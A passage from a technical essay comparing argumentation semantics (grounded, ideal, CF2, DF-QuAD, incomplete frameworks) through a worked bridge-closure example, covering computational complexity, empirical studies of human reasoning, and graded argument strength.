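**Ideal semantics** suits people who find grounded semantics too cautious but still want a single set with a complete defence. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. When P6 and P2 attack each other, it includes P2 and R, because no consistent position includes P6. In the case of the two engineers, it does not include R. The preferred extensions all contain R, but they have no reply to D1 in common, so the set they share cannot defend R.

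**CF2 semantics** deals with cycles with an odd number of arguments. Suppose a third engineer submits D5, which also refutes D1, and the three reports discredit each other in a ring, with D3 attacking D4, D4 attacking D5 and D5 attacking D3. No admissible set contains any of the reports, so R is undecided under preferred semantics. If the ring had two or four reports, R would be in every preferred extension. There is no obvious reason why an odd number of reports should be worse for R than an even number.

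CF2 treats both kinds of ring alike. The procedure works through the graph in stages:

1. Group the arguments into components. Two arguments are in the same component if one can follow the arrows from each to the other.
2. Start with a component that no other component attacks, and choose a conflict-free set in it that nobody can enlarge.
3. Delete the arguments in other components that the chosen set attacks. Apply the same procedure to what remains.

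The ring of engineers allows three choices, {D3}, {D4} and {D5}. Each removes D1, so R is in every CF2 extension. But the chosen reply may have no defence. If the owner chooses D3, for example, D5's attack on it goes unanswered.

The following table shows whether R passes in each case.

| Case | Grounded | Ideal | Every preferred | Every stable | Every semi-stable | Every CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
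| P2 and P3 attack each other | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Two contradictory engineers | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three engineers in a ring | no | no | no | none exist | no | yes |
| Unrelated quarrel | yes | yes | yes | none exist | yes | yes |
| P2 and P6 attack each other | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only P6 attacks P2 | no | no | no | none exist | no | yes |

The last row is a reason to be careful with CF2. R passes even though P6 contains a good objection to P2, because CF2 never selects an argument that attacks itself.

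### How hard each standard is to compute

The grounded extension is easy to compute. Each pass over the graph either labels at least one more argument or ends the procedure, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the graph gets larger. In technical terms, the problem is solvable in polynomial time (it is in the class P).

Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is NP-complete. If R is accepted, an admissible set containing R proves it, and anyone can check that set quickly. Finding the set may be much harder. A graph with 30 arguments has about a billion subsets of arguments, and each additional argument doubles that number. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Credulous acceptance under stable semantics is also NP-complete.

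Deciding sceptical acceptance under stable semantics is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer has the short proof instead. A single stable extension without R shows that R is not sceptically accepted.

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is even harder to decide (Π₂ᵖ-complete). A preferred extension without R would show that R fails, but confirming that a set is preferred means showing that no larger admissible set contains it, which is itself a hard search. This check is unnecessary if some admissible set attacks R, because that set lies inside a preferred extension, which cannot contain R.

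These results describe the worst case, and current programs usually do far better. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests them on a shared collection of graphs. The 2025 edition, described in Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner's *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, used 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments, and allowed 20 minutes of processor time per query. A program's score is its average time in seconds, with 2,400 seconds counted for every query it fails to finish.

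The table gives the best scores from ICCMA's *Results and Data*. The last column follows from the scoring rule, since too many unfinished queries would push the average above the reported score.

| Question about R | Complexity | Best program | Score | Unfinished queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | P | not tested | – | – |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete | mu-toksia | 88.2 | at most 11 |
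| Is it in some stable extension? | NP-complete | Fudge | 72.9 | at most 9 |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete | Fudge | 103.2 | at most 13 |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | mu-toksia | 127.2 | at most 17 |

The leading program answered at least 305 of the 322 queries even on the hardest question in the table. The competition dropped grounded semantics in 2021, presumably because its problems had become too easy to show differences between the programs.

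The exact programs must also return a witness for some answers, such as an admissible set containing R when they report that R is credulously accepted. This helps in testing advice because the owner can check the witness without trusting the program. A separate track allows faster programs that may make mistakes. With one minute per query, the best of these correctly answered 306 queries about sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics.

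A person can apply any of the standards by hand to a graph the size of the bridge example in a few minutes at most, so computing time is no reason to prefer one. Computing time starts to matter when software builds graphs with hundreds of arguments.

### Whether people reason this way

If people already followed one of these standards, that might be a reason to adopt it. Researchers have looked for such a standard in several experiments, with mixed results.

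Iyad Rahwan and colleagues tested reinstatement with 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Participants rated their confidence in a conclusion from 1 to 7. The average was 5.9 when they saw only the argument for it, 4.0 after they saw an argument attacking that one, and 5.2 after they saw a third argument that defeated the attacker.

A second study, with 47 people, compared ordinary reinstatement with the pattern of the two contradictory engineers. In one example, the argument is that Cody cannot escape by flying because Cody does not fly. The objection is that Cody is a bird, and the two replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Rahwan and colleagues found that two contradictory replies restored confidence about as well as a single reply, with no significant difference between the groups. This held whether or not participants thought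 one reply was better than the other. The result counts against grounded semantics as a description of how people reason, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first study with more people. Among the 103 who finished, average confidence was 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after reinstatement. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that seeing one objection makes people consider others. If the surprise of a new objection caused the drop in confidence, showing all the arguments at once should have prevented it, but a separate group who saw them together averaged only 5.12.

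Rahwan and colleagues suggest that persuasive software may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. A person testing advice needs to see those objections, so a system designed to persuade the owner should not choose which objections go on the graph.

**Contradictory replies and odd cycles.** In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. The students judged each argument alone, discussed it in a group, and then gave a final answer. Sixty students saw two contradictory replies to one objection. In the scientific example, an article says that amylase is not an enzyme. Two laboratories correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is an active enzyme and the other that it is inactive.

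On the arguments where the standards disagree, preferred and CF2 semantics predicted all the answers in the scientific example, while grounded semantics predicted none. In a mathematical example, the figures were 97.5% and 2.5%. The difference was smaller for news reports, at 67.5% and 27.5%, perhaps because participants doubted a story in which Donald Trump shot a lion.

The amylase result is less surprising than it looks, because the two laboratories disagreed only about whether amylase is active. Both found mistakes in the article and concluded that amylase is an enzyme. If that shared finding were a separate argument, it would defeat the objection under grounded semantics too. The Cody example is a better test because "rabbit" and "cat" have no such finding in common.

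Another 25 students saw three replies that attacked each other in a ring. CF2 predicted 56% of the answers on which the standards disagree, and grounded and preferred semantics predicted 12%. None of the three predicted the remaining 32%.

**Complex graphs.** The 2019 study used 12 graphs of three to eight arguments each. Its 61 participants imagined looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In a typical argument, Hans calls Irina untrustworthy and says there is treasure behind the bridge. Cramer and Guillaume chose this fictional setting so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

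An answer counted as coherent if it fitted the participant's own verdicts on the attackers. For example, anyone who accepts an argument should reject whatever it attacks. By this measure, 86.7% of the answers were coherent, and 49 participants gave coherent answers more than 80% of the time. The table shows how many answers each standard predicted. Its last column covers the 27 coherent participants who departed from grounded semantics at least once without becoming incoherent.

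| Standard | All 61 | 49 coherent participants | 27 who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% |

The high score for grounded semantics calls for caution because 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided under it. Someone who always answered "undecided" would have matched it on 80% of the arguments. The other 22 coherent participants may have been using a simple rule, such as answering "undecided" whenever they had any doubt. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task encouraged this, which would explain why grounded semantics did so much better than in their 2018 study.

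CF2 did badly on one graph, which had a cycle of six arguments. Critics had already called its treatment of such cycles unintuitive. Two opposite arguments in the cycle form a maximal conflict-free set, so CF2 allows it, even though two of the remaining arguments are neither accepted nor attacked by an accepted argument.

Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter studied the earlier step of identifying the attacks in ordinary text. They collected 80 usable responses from 69 people about two dialogues on flu vaccines. As each dialogue unfolded in five steps, participants said how much they agreed with each statement and how the statements were related.

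In the first dialogue, no more than half of the 40 participants saw all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30% did at the last one. Only seven saw them at all five steps. The misreadings began with the first two statements, that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and that staff are often exposed to the virus and so should have them. Eighteen people read the second as a reason against the first, but another 18 read it as a reason for the first. Polberg and Hunter also found that people used knowledge they had not disclosed, and that new and correct information did not always change their beliefs.

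### Whether human behaviour can justify a standard

Prakken argues that experiments like these can only partly validate a model of argumentation. Dung's semantics are supposed to describe how people should argue, and a study of how people do argue cannot establish how they should. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare this with probability theory. People are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, but researchers generally don't treat that as a reason to revise the theory.

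Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues, however, cite Pollock's view that internalised rules guide human reasoning. If so, careful answers are evidence of what those rules are, and mistakes are departures from them. Cramer and Guillaume's studies used group discussions to try to get such careful answers. But 22 participants in the treasure-hunt study followed grounded semantics and 27 did not, so the study does not reveal one shared rule that an adviser could adopt.

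Prakken does allow experiments a smaller role, which is to check whether a standard uses concepts that come naturally to people, because otherwise they cannot apply it. The evidence is fairly encouraging for the three verdicts, since most of the treasure hunters gave coherent answers after only three worked examples. It is much less encouraging for drawing the graph. The owner of the bridge can probably expect colleagues to follow the labels, but should not expect them to find the same arrows in a transcript.

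Polberg and Hunter conclude from their data that models need arrows for support as well as attack. Prakken replies that they did not consider representing support inside arguments, as ASPIC+ does. Some of their "statements" were complete arguments and others were bare claims, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two approaches.

Experiments can also correct a factual claim in an argument about norms. Horty reported that most people were suspicious of floating conclusions, the term researchers use for conclusions like R in the case of the two engineers. The participants in Dubai and Luxembourg mostly did not share that suspicion. This weakens the appeal to common opinion, but it does not make it less likely that both engineers are wrong.

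CF2 is the clearest example of the gap between prediction and justification. It was the best or joint best predictor in both of Cramer and Guillaume's studies, but they point out that combining it with ASPIC+ can violate the basic requirement that anyone who accepts some statements must also accept whatever strictly follows from them. An adviser who broke this requirement would be reasoning badly, even if many people did the same.

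Prakken prefers to validate an abstract model by showing that it fits more detailed theories of argument that researchers have good reason to accept. This supports Dung's general approach but does not settle how strict the test should be, because one can apply grounded, preferred or stable semantics to the graph that ASPIC+ produces. The choice has to depend on what happens if the advice is wrong.

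### Matching the standard to the decision

**High-stakes advice that nobody can undo**, such as a recommendation to demolish a bridge, should pass under grounded semantics. A grounded defence is never circular, so it doesn't depend on someone settling a standoff by choosing a side. If the recommendation is undecided, the bridge's owner should wait and investigate. I would make an exception only when a recommendation belongs to every preferred extension because either of two conflicting replies defends it, and those replies cover every possibility.

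Before applying the strict standard, the owner should work out which mistake would do more harm. Wrongly closing the bridge to lorries means long diversions, but wrongly leaving it open could kill people. If the owner lets lorries cross until R has a grounded defence, the strict standard makes the more harmful mistake more likely. The owner should instead require a grounded defence of the claim that lorries can safely cross, which needs its own arguments and objections.

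**Reversible advice** can pass under credulous preferred semantics. If the owner can reopen the bridge next week, one consistent defence of R may be enough for a temporary closure. The owner should record the extension that supports it and the unresolved dispute it depends on, which in the two-way version is over the meaning of the emergency clause. Someone should settle that dispute by a fixed date. P1 is also credulously accepted, so the owner must be willing to risk breaching the code in the meantime.

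**Time-limited advice** should be tested first with the grounded labelling, which is quick to compute and easy to check. If R is accepted or rejected there, checking preferred extensions cannot change the result. If R is undecided, the next step is to look for one admissible set that contains it. Finding one is enough for the owner to act if the action is easy to reverse, and checking every preferred extension can wait. Stable and semi-stable semantics are poor tie-breakers here, because an irrelevant argument can decide the result. If the deadline arrives and the action is hard to reverse, the owner should fall back on the burden of persuasion assigned before the dispute began.

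## Weighing objections of different strength

Suppose a resident objects that closing the bridge to lorries would delay one parcel delivery a week. If this argument attacks R and nothing defeats it, R is rejected, just as it would be if the objection were serious. If the owner ranks safety above convenience, the attack fails and the objection has no effect. Neither result is right for an objection that should count slightly against R.

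If nineteen more residents make similar complaints and the ranking blocks every attack, R is as secure as if nobody had objected, although twenty small harms may add up to a large one. Similarly, if gauge 2 also records too much strain, the owner can add a second argument for the closure, but this does not strengthen R itself.

### Support and base scores

The researchers who drew the conversation about Tom's hike as a chain added arrows for support. A framework with both attack and support is called bipolar. A quantitative bipolar framework also gives each argument a base score, which is its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, define such a framework by four parts. In the notation used for Dung's pair, it is:

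QBAF = (AR, attacks, supports, τ), where τ : AR → [0, 1]

τ(a) is the base score of argument a. A gradual semantics is a rule that turns the base scores and arrows into a final strength σ(a) for each argument, usually also between 0 and 1. This number replaces the three verdicts.

### The DF-QuAD formulas

Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced DF-QuAD, a widely used gradual semantics, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016). An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score. The calculation starts from these arguments and works towards the recommendation.

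For every other argument, one first combines the attackers into a single force and the supporters into another. If the arguments to combine have final strengths x₁, …, xₖ, their force is:

F(x₁, …, xₖ) = 1 − (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − xₖ)

With nothing to combine, F is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a force of 0.75, and no number of attackers can have a force above 1. Let v⁻ be the force of a's attackers and v⁺ the force of its supporters. The final strength of a, as *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, is then:

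- σ(a) = τ(a), if v⁻ = v⁺
- σ(a) = τ(a) × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)), if v⁻ > v⁺
- σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁺ > v⁻

When the attackers are stronger, argument a loses a fraction of its base score equal to the difference between the two forces. When the supporters are stronger, a gains that same fraction of the distance between its base score and 1.

DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because it removes a fault in an earlier method, QuAD, which averaged the forces of support and attack whenever both were present. Rago and colleagues illustrate the fault with engineers choosing how to control a dining room's ventilation. With one supporting argument, letting the occupants control it scored 0.95. Adding the objection that careless users could cause losses cut the score to 0.675 under QuAD. Under DF-QuAD the score is 0.85, and the drop shrinks to zero as the objection gets weaker.

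Weak objections now add up. If R has a base score of 0.8 and each resident's complaint has a strength of 0.1, one complaint lowers R to 0.72, four lower it to 0.52 and five to 0.47. But the formula treats the complaints as independent, so the same problem counts twice if two residents describe the same late parcel or one resident splits a complaint in two.

### The bridge graph with scores

Suppose the owner gives R a base score of 0.8 and scores the objections and replies as follows:

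| Objection | Base score | Reply | Reply's score | Objection's final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.6 | D2 | 0.9 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06 |
| P1 | 0.7 | P2 | 0.5 | 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35 |
| A1 | 0.4 | A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08 |

The combined force of the objections and the final strength of R are:

v⁻ = 1 − (0.94 × 0.65 × 0.92) = 0.438

σ(R) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.438) = 0.45

R fails if the owner accepts only recommendations that score at least 0.5, but it passes the grounded test on the same graph.

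The two tests give different results because they treat answered objections differently. In Dung's test, P2 is accepted, so P1 is defeated and has no further effect. In the graded test, P2 has a strength of only 0.5, so P1 keeps half its strength, and D1 and A1 also keep a little of theirs. If every base score were 1, the results would match. Rago and colleagues show that, for graphs without cycles, DF-QuAD then gives a strength of 1 to every argument in the grounded extension and 0 to all the others. Their method covered only graphs of this kind.

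The result can also be read as a probability. Suppose each argument is sound with a probability equal to its base score, independently of the others, and we delete the unsound ones. On a tree of attacks like the bridge graph, the probability that R remains and passes the grounded test is exactly its DF-QuAD strength, 0.45. The ordinary grounded test is the case where all seven arguments are sound. This reading doesn't hold if the graph includes support or if the base scores aren't probabilities.

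### How the verdict depends on P2

With the other scores fixed, the strength of R depends on P2 as follows:

σ(R) = 0.692 × (0.3 + 0.7 × τ(P2))

| Base score of P2 | Final strength of P1 | Final strength of R | At least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.55 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | yes |

R reaches the threshold when P2 scores about 0.604. Raising P2's score from 0.60 to 0.61 therefore changes the decision from rejecting the closure to accepting it, and nobody can judge an argument about an emergency clause that finely.

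*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) describes several ways to measure how much one argument influences another, including removing the argument and changing its base score slightly. In the bridge graph, these two measures rank the replies D2 and P2 differently. Removing D2 lowers R by 0.26, compared with 0.24 for P2, but raising P2's score by 0.1 adds 0.048 to R, compared with 0.029 for D2. The small changes are more useful to the owner because they show where further work would help. Even complete certainty about the recalibration would leave R at 0.48, so the emergency clause is the next thing to investigate.

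Rago and colleagues point out that a user can use the same arithmetic to work backwards from a desired result to the scores that produce it, and that this is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. For example, an adviser who knows the threshold can work out that P2 needs a score of 0.61.

A single number can hide whether an argument is rejected or undecided. If we add P3, the argument that the clause covers only immediate danger, with a base score of 0.5, R ends at 0.33 when P3 attacks P2 but P2 doesn't attack back, and at 0.37 when they attack each other. Under Dung's test, R is rejected in the first case and undecided in the second. If P2 and P3 both have a base score of 1 and attack each other, repeated updating switches both strengths between 1 and 0 forever, so neither has a final strength.

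### Other formulas give other answers

DF-QuAD is only one gradual semantics. Another, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of the attackers instead of multiplying what they leave intact. For an argument with attackers but no supporters, the formula that Han and colleagues use comes to:

σ(a) = τ(a) / (1 + s²), where s is the sum of the attackers' final strengths

On the bridge graph, this gives R a strength of 0.35. Even if all three replies had a perfect score of 1, R would reach only 0.46, because a perfect reply removes half of an objection's strength under quadratic energy. With DF-QuAD, perfect replies would restore R to 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore much harder to meet under quadratic energy than under DF-QuAD.

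In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) measured how often such differences change a decision. Their example was a robot choosing whether to feed a patient slowly or quickly, with six arguments to weigh. Over 30,000 random samples of preferences and settings, quadratic energy and a third method, the Euler-based semantics, made the same choice at least 96% of the time. DF-QuAD agreed with each of them in 81% to 85% of cases. It differed most when base scores were close to 0 or 1, because a very strong attacker or supporter then almost decides the result alone.

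Some methods do not let weak objections add up. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) includes a method that considers only the strongest attacker, so twenty complaints about parcels count no more than one. Another method gives more weight to the number of attackers than to their quality. The choice of formula determines whether small objections accumulate, so the owner should make it deliberately.

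### What a base score means

A number such as 0.7 for P1 needs a source. Civit and colleagues list several that researchers have used, including experts' judgements, users' votes and film critics' reviews. Some systems get the number from a language model. In Civit and colleagues' own method, the user only has to order the arguments, saying which matter more and which matter much more, and a function spaces the scores accordingly. This is easier than inventing numbers, but somebody still has to choose the top and bottom of the range, and Civit and colleagues found that such choices sometimes reversed the robot's decision.

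It must also be clear what the number means. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) says that an initial strength can represent either credence in an argument or its importance. The two can differ. The owner may be certain that the second inspection never happened but consider it a formality, or may doubt that the code requires it but consider a breach serious. Either case could be given a strength of 0.7, and the formula would treat them alike.

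If the owner gave R a base score of 0.8 instead of 1 partly because gauges sometimes fail, including D1 counts that doubt twice.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) acknowledges these limits. It describes its strengths as comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities, and says that its authors chose the base scores in their worked example to illustrate the method. In their software, the agent that writes an argument also assigns its score. The equivalent here would be the adviser scoring P2. Their formula gives an argument with no attackers or supporters a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score is 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept every such argument.

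### Counting defenders

Some graded methods rely on the shape of the graph instead of base scores. One, by Grossi and Modgil, favors arguments with fewer attackers and more defenders. Prakken and de Winter test the preference for more defenders with two graphs, each containing an argument with one attacker. In the first graph, one defender attacks that attacker, and in the second, two defenders do. Grossi and Modgil's method ranks the argument with two defenders higher.

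But suppose the single defender cannot be attacked, because it uses only certain premises and strict rules, while anyone could still challenge the other two. Then the argument with one defender is arguably better justified than the argument with two. In the bridge graph, a calibration that the owner can repeat on the spot may be a better answer to D1 than two technicians' recollections.

DF-QuAD can partly avoid this criticism if the unassailable reply has a base score of 1 and the two recollections score less. However, a base score usually reflects how good a reply looks now, not whether someone could attack it later. If all three replies score 0.9, the two recollections together outweigh the unassailable one.

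Counting attackers can lead to the same mistake. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken compares an argument that has one unanswerable attacker with one that has two attackers someone could still defeat. The argument with more attackers is in the better position, because a later reply could rescue it.

Support needs similar care. If each point on the graph is a single statement, its supporters and attackers are reasons for and against it, and weighing them makes sense. But if each point is a whole argument, a "supporter" may be one of the argument's own steps, and extra steps make the argument longer and easier to attack. Two supporters may also back the same premise and leave another premise unsupported.

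### Logical, dialectical and rhetorical strength

More broadly, Prakken complains that researchers often propose a measure of strength without saying what kind they mean. He distinguishes three kinds, following Aristotle.

**Logical strength** is how well an argument supports its conclusion. It has two parts. Inferential strength depends only on the argument's own premises and steps, such as how well the strain readings support the closure. Contextual strength also depends on the other arguments on the graph. Dung's verdicts measure contextual strength.

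**Dialectical strength** is how well an argument can withstand further challenge in a discussion. An argument with fewer premises gives opponents less to attack, and Prakken notes that many decision-makers give as little justification as possible to reduce the risk of a successful appeal.

**Rhetorical strength** is how well an argument persuades its audience, which only psychological evidence can establish.

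An argument can become more persuasive while its calculated strength falls. Suppose the adviser presents R, raises D1 before anyone else does, and answers it with D2. Dealing with an objection in advance is an old persuasive technique and may well win over the owner, but under DF-QuAD it lowers R's strength from 0.8 to 0.75. Conversely, a minimal report might be hard to attack and still leave the owner unconvinced.

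Surviving an objection can count in R's favour. Prakken and de Winter describe a process in which people test a hypothesis by searching for counterarguments. A hypothesis that survives such a test can reasonably be considered better justified than an untested one. DF-QuAD cannot represent this, because an attack never raises the strength of its target. R scored 0.8 before anyone examined it and 0.45 after three objections and three replies, and the lower score partly reflects testing that the owner should welcome.

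In *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, Prakken (2024) measures dialectical strength by the number of ways someone could successfully attack an argument by adding to the graph. Most principles that other researchers have proposed for argument strength fail under this measure, but that does not refute them as accounts of logical strength. Prakken quotes Leila Amgoud's view that attacks expose weaknesses in an argument's premises, reasoning or claim, so an argument is stronger the less others attack it. This is plausible if every attack reveals a real weakness, but much less so if an attack is mistaken.

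### The case for grading

People who favour gradual methods can accept much of this. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues call the search for a universally best method of decision support ill-posed. They argue for comparing methods by their modelling assumptions as well as their results, with help from experts in the field. Civit and colleagues add that many decisions need a single answer, whereas Dung's semantics may return several acceptable options or none.

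Researchers have also started to address the complaint about missing structure. *Ranking-based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation* (2023) ranks arguments built from logical formulas, and *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends gradual methods to a system that represents the assumptions behind each argument. Determining where the scores come from is harder. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* reported in 2021 that there was no standard way to derive an argument's base score from its structure.

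Han and colleagues offer some evidence that grading can help in practice. Over six collections of debates and discussions, their graded method predicted 78.4% of outcomes correctly, compared with 75.4% when a language model received grounded verdicts and credibility scores instead. On fact-checking, however, a version of their grounded method did at least as well as the graded one in all six comparisons. Prakken's account of argument strength helps explain the difference. One of the debate collections counts the side that gained more audience support as the winner, so a correct prediction there is evidence about rhetorical strength, whereas the bridge's owner needs to know whether the closure is justified.

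### When to use numbers

Numbers are most useful when objections differ in degree and one consideration can reasonably make up for another, as with delays, noise and the cost of a diversion. Numbers are also better for comparing options than for deciding whether a single option is acceptable. If the same people score a full closure and a weight limit on the same scale, the owner can choose the option that scores better without defending a threshold.

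Legal conditions such as P1 should stay out of the weighing, because unrelated evidence can outweigh them. If the owner adds the reading from gauge 2 as a supporter of R with a strength of just 0.1, R rises from 0.45 to 0.53 and passes. If the reading has a strength of 0.6, R rises to 0.83, higher than before anyone objected. Yet a second strain reading has no bearing on whether the code permits a closure after one inspection. The owner should settle P1 with Dung's test, and weigh the other considerations only if P1 is defeated.

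An average can also hide a dispute. Suppose one lawyer is certain that the emergency clause applies and scores P2 at 1, while another is certain that the clause does not apply and scores P2 at 0. Their average is 0.5, which gives R a strength of 0.45. Neither lawyer believes this number, since one would put R at 0.69 and the other at 0.21. Collecting more scores would not resolve their disagreement about what the clause means, so the owner should see both figures and the reason they differ.

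If the owner uses a threshold, they should fix it before anyone assigns scores, and someone other than the adviser should score the replies. A useful report on the bridge would read: "R passes the grounded test. Its DF-QuAD strength is 0.45, below our threshold of 0.5. It would pass if P2 scored above 0.60, and our two lawyers disagree about P2."

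## Allowing for objections that no one has raised yet

A report that R passes the grounded test describes the graph on the day of the test. Suppose an engineer then points out that the strain limit in the advising system's settings is for a different type of bridge. Call this argument N. It attacks R, and nobody has an answer to it. The grounded calculation now begins:

F(∅) = {D2, P2, A2, N}

N attacks R, so R is rejected. The three replies are unchanged, but none attacks N. The graph still has no cycles, so R is also rejected under preferred and stable semantics.

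An unanswered attack on a reply has the same effect, so the exposed arguments in the original graph are R, D2, P2 and A2. More attacks on D1, P1 or A1 would change nothing, because those objections are already rejected.

Every pass is provisional, but some are more secure than others. The owner usually has some idea of which objections might still be raised, and can check in advance whether they would change the result.

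### Listing what might turn up

Suppose three more arguments could join the bridge graph, depending on facts that nobody has checked yet:

| Label | Argument | What it attacks | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | The maintenance log shows that the technicians recalibrated gauge 2, not gauge 4. | D2 | read the log |
| Y2 | The certifying body withdrew the extension in May. | A2 | call the certifying body |
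| Y3 | A reference gauge next to gauge 4 gives the same readings. | D1 | fit a reference gauge |

Each would have better evidence than its target, so the target would not attack it back.

An incomplete framework is a graph that marks some of its arguments and attacks as uncertain. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, a doctoral thesis written with funding from the Dutch police, defines it by four parts. In the notation used for Dung's pair, it is:

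IAF = (AR, AR?, attacks, attacks?)

AR contains the arguments that are certainly on the graph, and AR? contains those that may or may not be. The attacks divide the same way. Here AR is the original seven arguments, AR? is {Y1, Y2, Y3}, and all nine attacks are certain, so each one applies whenever both of its arguments are present. If nobody knew whether the strain readings were older than the recalibration, the attack from D2 to D1 would belong in "attacks?".

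A completion settles every uncertain argument and attack one way or the other, which produces an ordinary framework. Three uncertain arguments give eight completions:

| Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Original objections that stand | Verdict on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | absent | none | accepted |
| absent | absent | present | none | accepted |
| present | absent | present | none | accepted |
| present | absent | absent | D1 | rejected |
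| absent | present | absent | A1 | rejected |
| absent | present | present | A1 | rejected |
| present | present | absent | D1, A1 | rejected |
| present | present | present | A1 | rejected |

R is accepted in three of the eight completions, those where Y2 is absent and either Y1 is absent or Y3 is present. This gives R a 3/8 probability of acceptance only if all eight are equally likely.

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. R is possibly but not necessarily accepted. It met every standard on the original graph, but that graph is only one of the completions, shown in the first row of the table.

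### Stability

An argument is stable if its verdict is the same in every completion, so no further information from the list can change that verdict. R is not stable yet, but P1 is, because P2 has no uncertain attackers and defeats P1 in all eight completions. The owner can therefore stop asking about the second inspection.

Necessary acceptance is the same as stable acceptance. Stability is more useful because it also covers arguments that are bound to be rejected or undecided, and a search for information can also end once rejection is certain. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), by Mailly and Rossit, proposed using stability in negotiations, where an agent could recognise that it should stop bargaining and accept the other side's offer.

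The reasons for a verdict can change even if the verdict does not. If Y1 and Y3 are present and Y2 is absent, R is accepted because of Y3, and D2 is rejected. An owner who must publish the reasons for a closure may want the whole set {D2, P2, A2, R} to be secure, not only R. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies this problem of whether a given set remains an extension.

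### Why Y2 comes first

When a verdict is unstable, the owner wants to settle as few uncertainties as possible. Odekerken defines relevance with this in mind. A partial completion settles some of the uncertain arguments and attacks and leaves the others open. It is minimal for a verdict if it makes that verdict stable and would no longer do so with more left open. Adding or removing an uncertain argument is relevant if it is part of some minimal partial completion. For R, these are:

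- **Stably accepted:** Y2 absent and Y1 absent, or Y2 absent and Y3 present.
- **Stably rejected:** Y2 present, or Y1 present and Y3 absent.

All three arguments appear, so all three checks are relevant, but the check on Y2 is the most useful. If the certifying body did withdraw the extension, R is rejected and the search ends after one phone call. If it did not, R is accepted in three of the four remaining completions. No single answer about Y1 or Y3 can settle the verdict, and R cannot be stably accepted until somebody has ruled out Y2.

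Suppose each of the three is as likely to be present as absent, independently of the others. The owner then needs an average of 1.75 checks to reach a stable verdict when starting with Y2, and at least 2.25 when starting with Y1 or Y3. If the chances for Y1 and Y3 stay even, Y2 is still the best place to start as long as the chance of a withdrawal is above one in six. The checks may also differ in cost, and here a phone call is much cheaper than fitting a gauge.

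The log is the best second check. If it records that the technicians recalibrated gauge 4, R is stably accepted and Y3 is no longer relevant, so nobody needs to fit a reference gauge.

The definition of relevance doesn't rank the checks. Odekerken leaves the ranking to future work and suggests basing it on records of earlier inquiries or on probabilities, as in the calculation above.

Under grounded semantics, deciding whether a verdict is stable is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a check is relevant is NP-complete. Odekerken's programs are still fast enough for graphs with hundreds of arguments.

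### Objections that depend on each other

Counting eight completions assumes that Y1, Y2 and Y3 are independent, but often they would not be. Suppose the reference readings in Y3 could only have come from the technicians' visit to gauge 4 yesterday. If the log shows that the technicians went to gauge 2 instead, there are no such readings, so Y1 and Y3 cannot both be present. That leaves six completions, and R is accepted in two of them.

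Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, examine incomplete frameworks with explicit dependencies. A dependency can forbid certain arguments from occurring together, require at least one argument from a set, or require one argument to occur whenever another does. They prove that incomplete frameworks without dependencies cannot reproduce all the patterns of uncertainty that arise in ASPIC+ when premises or rules are uncertain, while frameworks with dependencies can.

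Listing uncertain facts is therefore safer than listing uncertain arguments. One can then build the arguments that each combination of facts would allow, which automatically accounts for the dependencies. The best-documented practical use of stability works this way.

### Fraud complaints at the Dutch police

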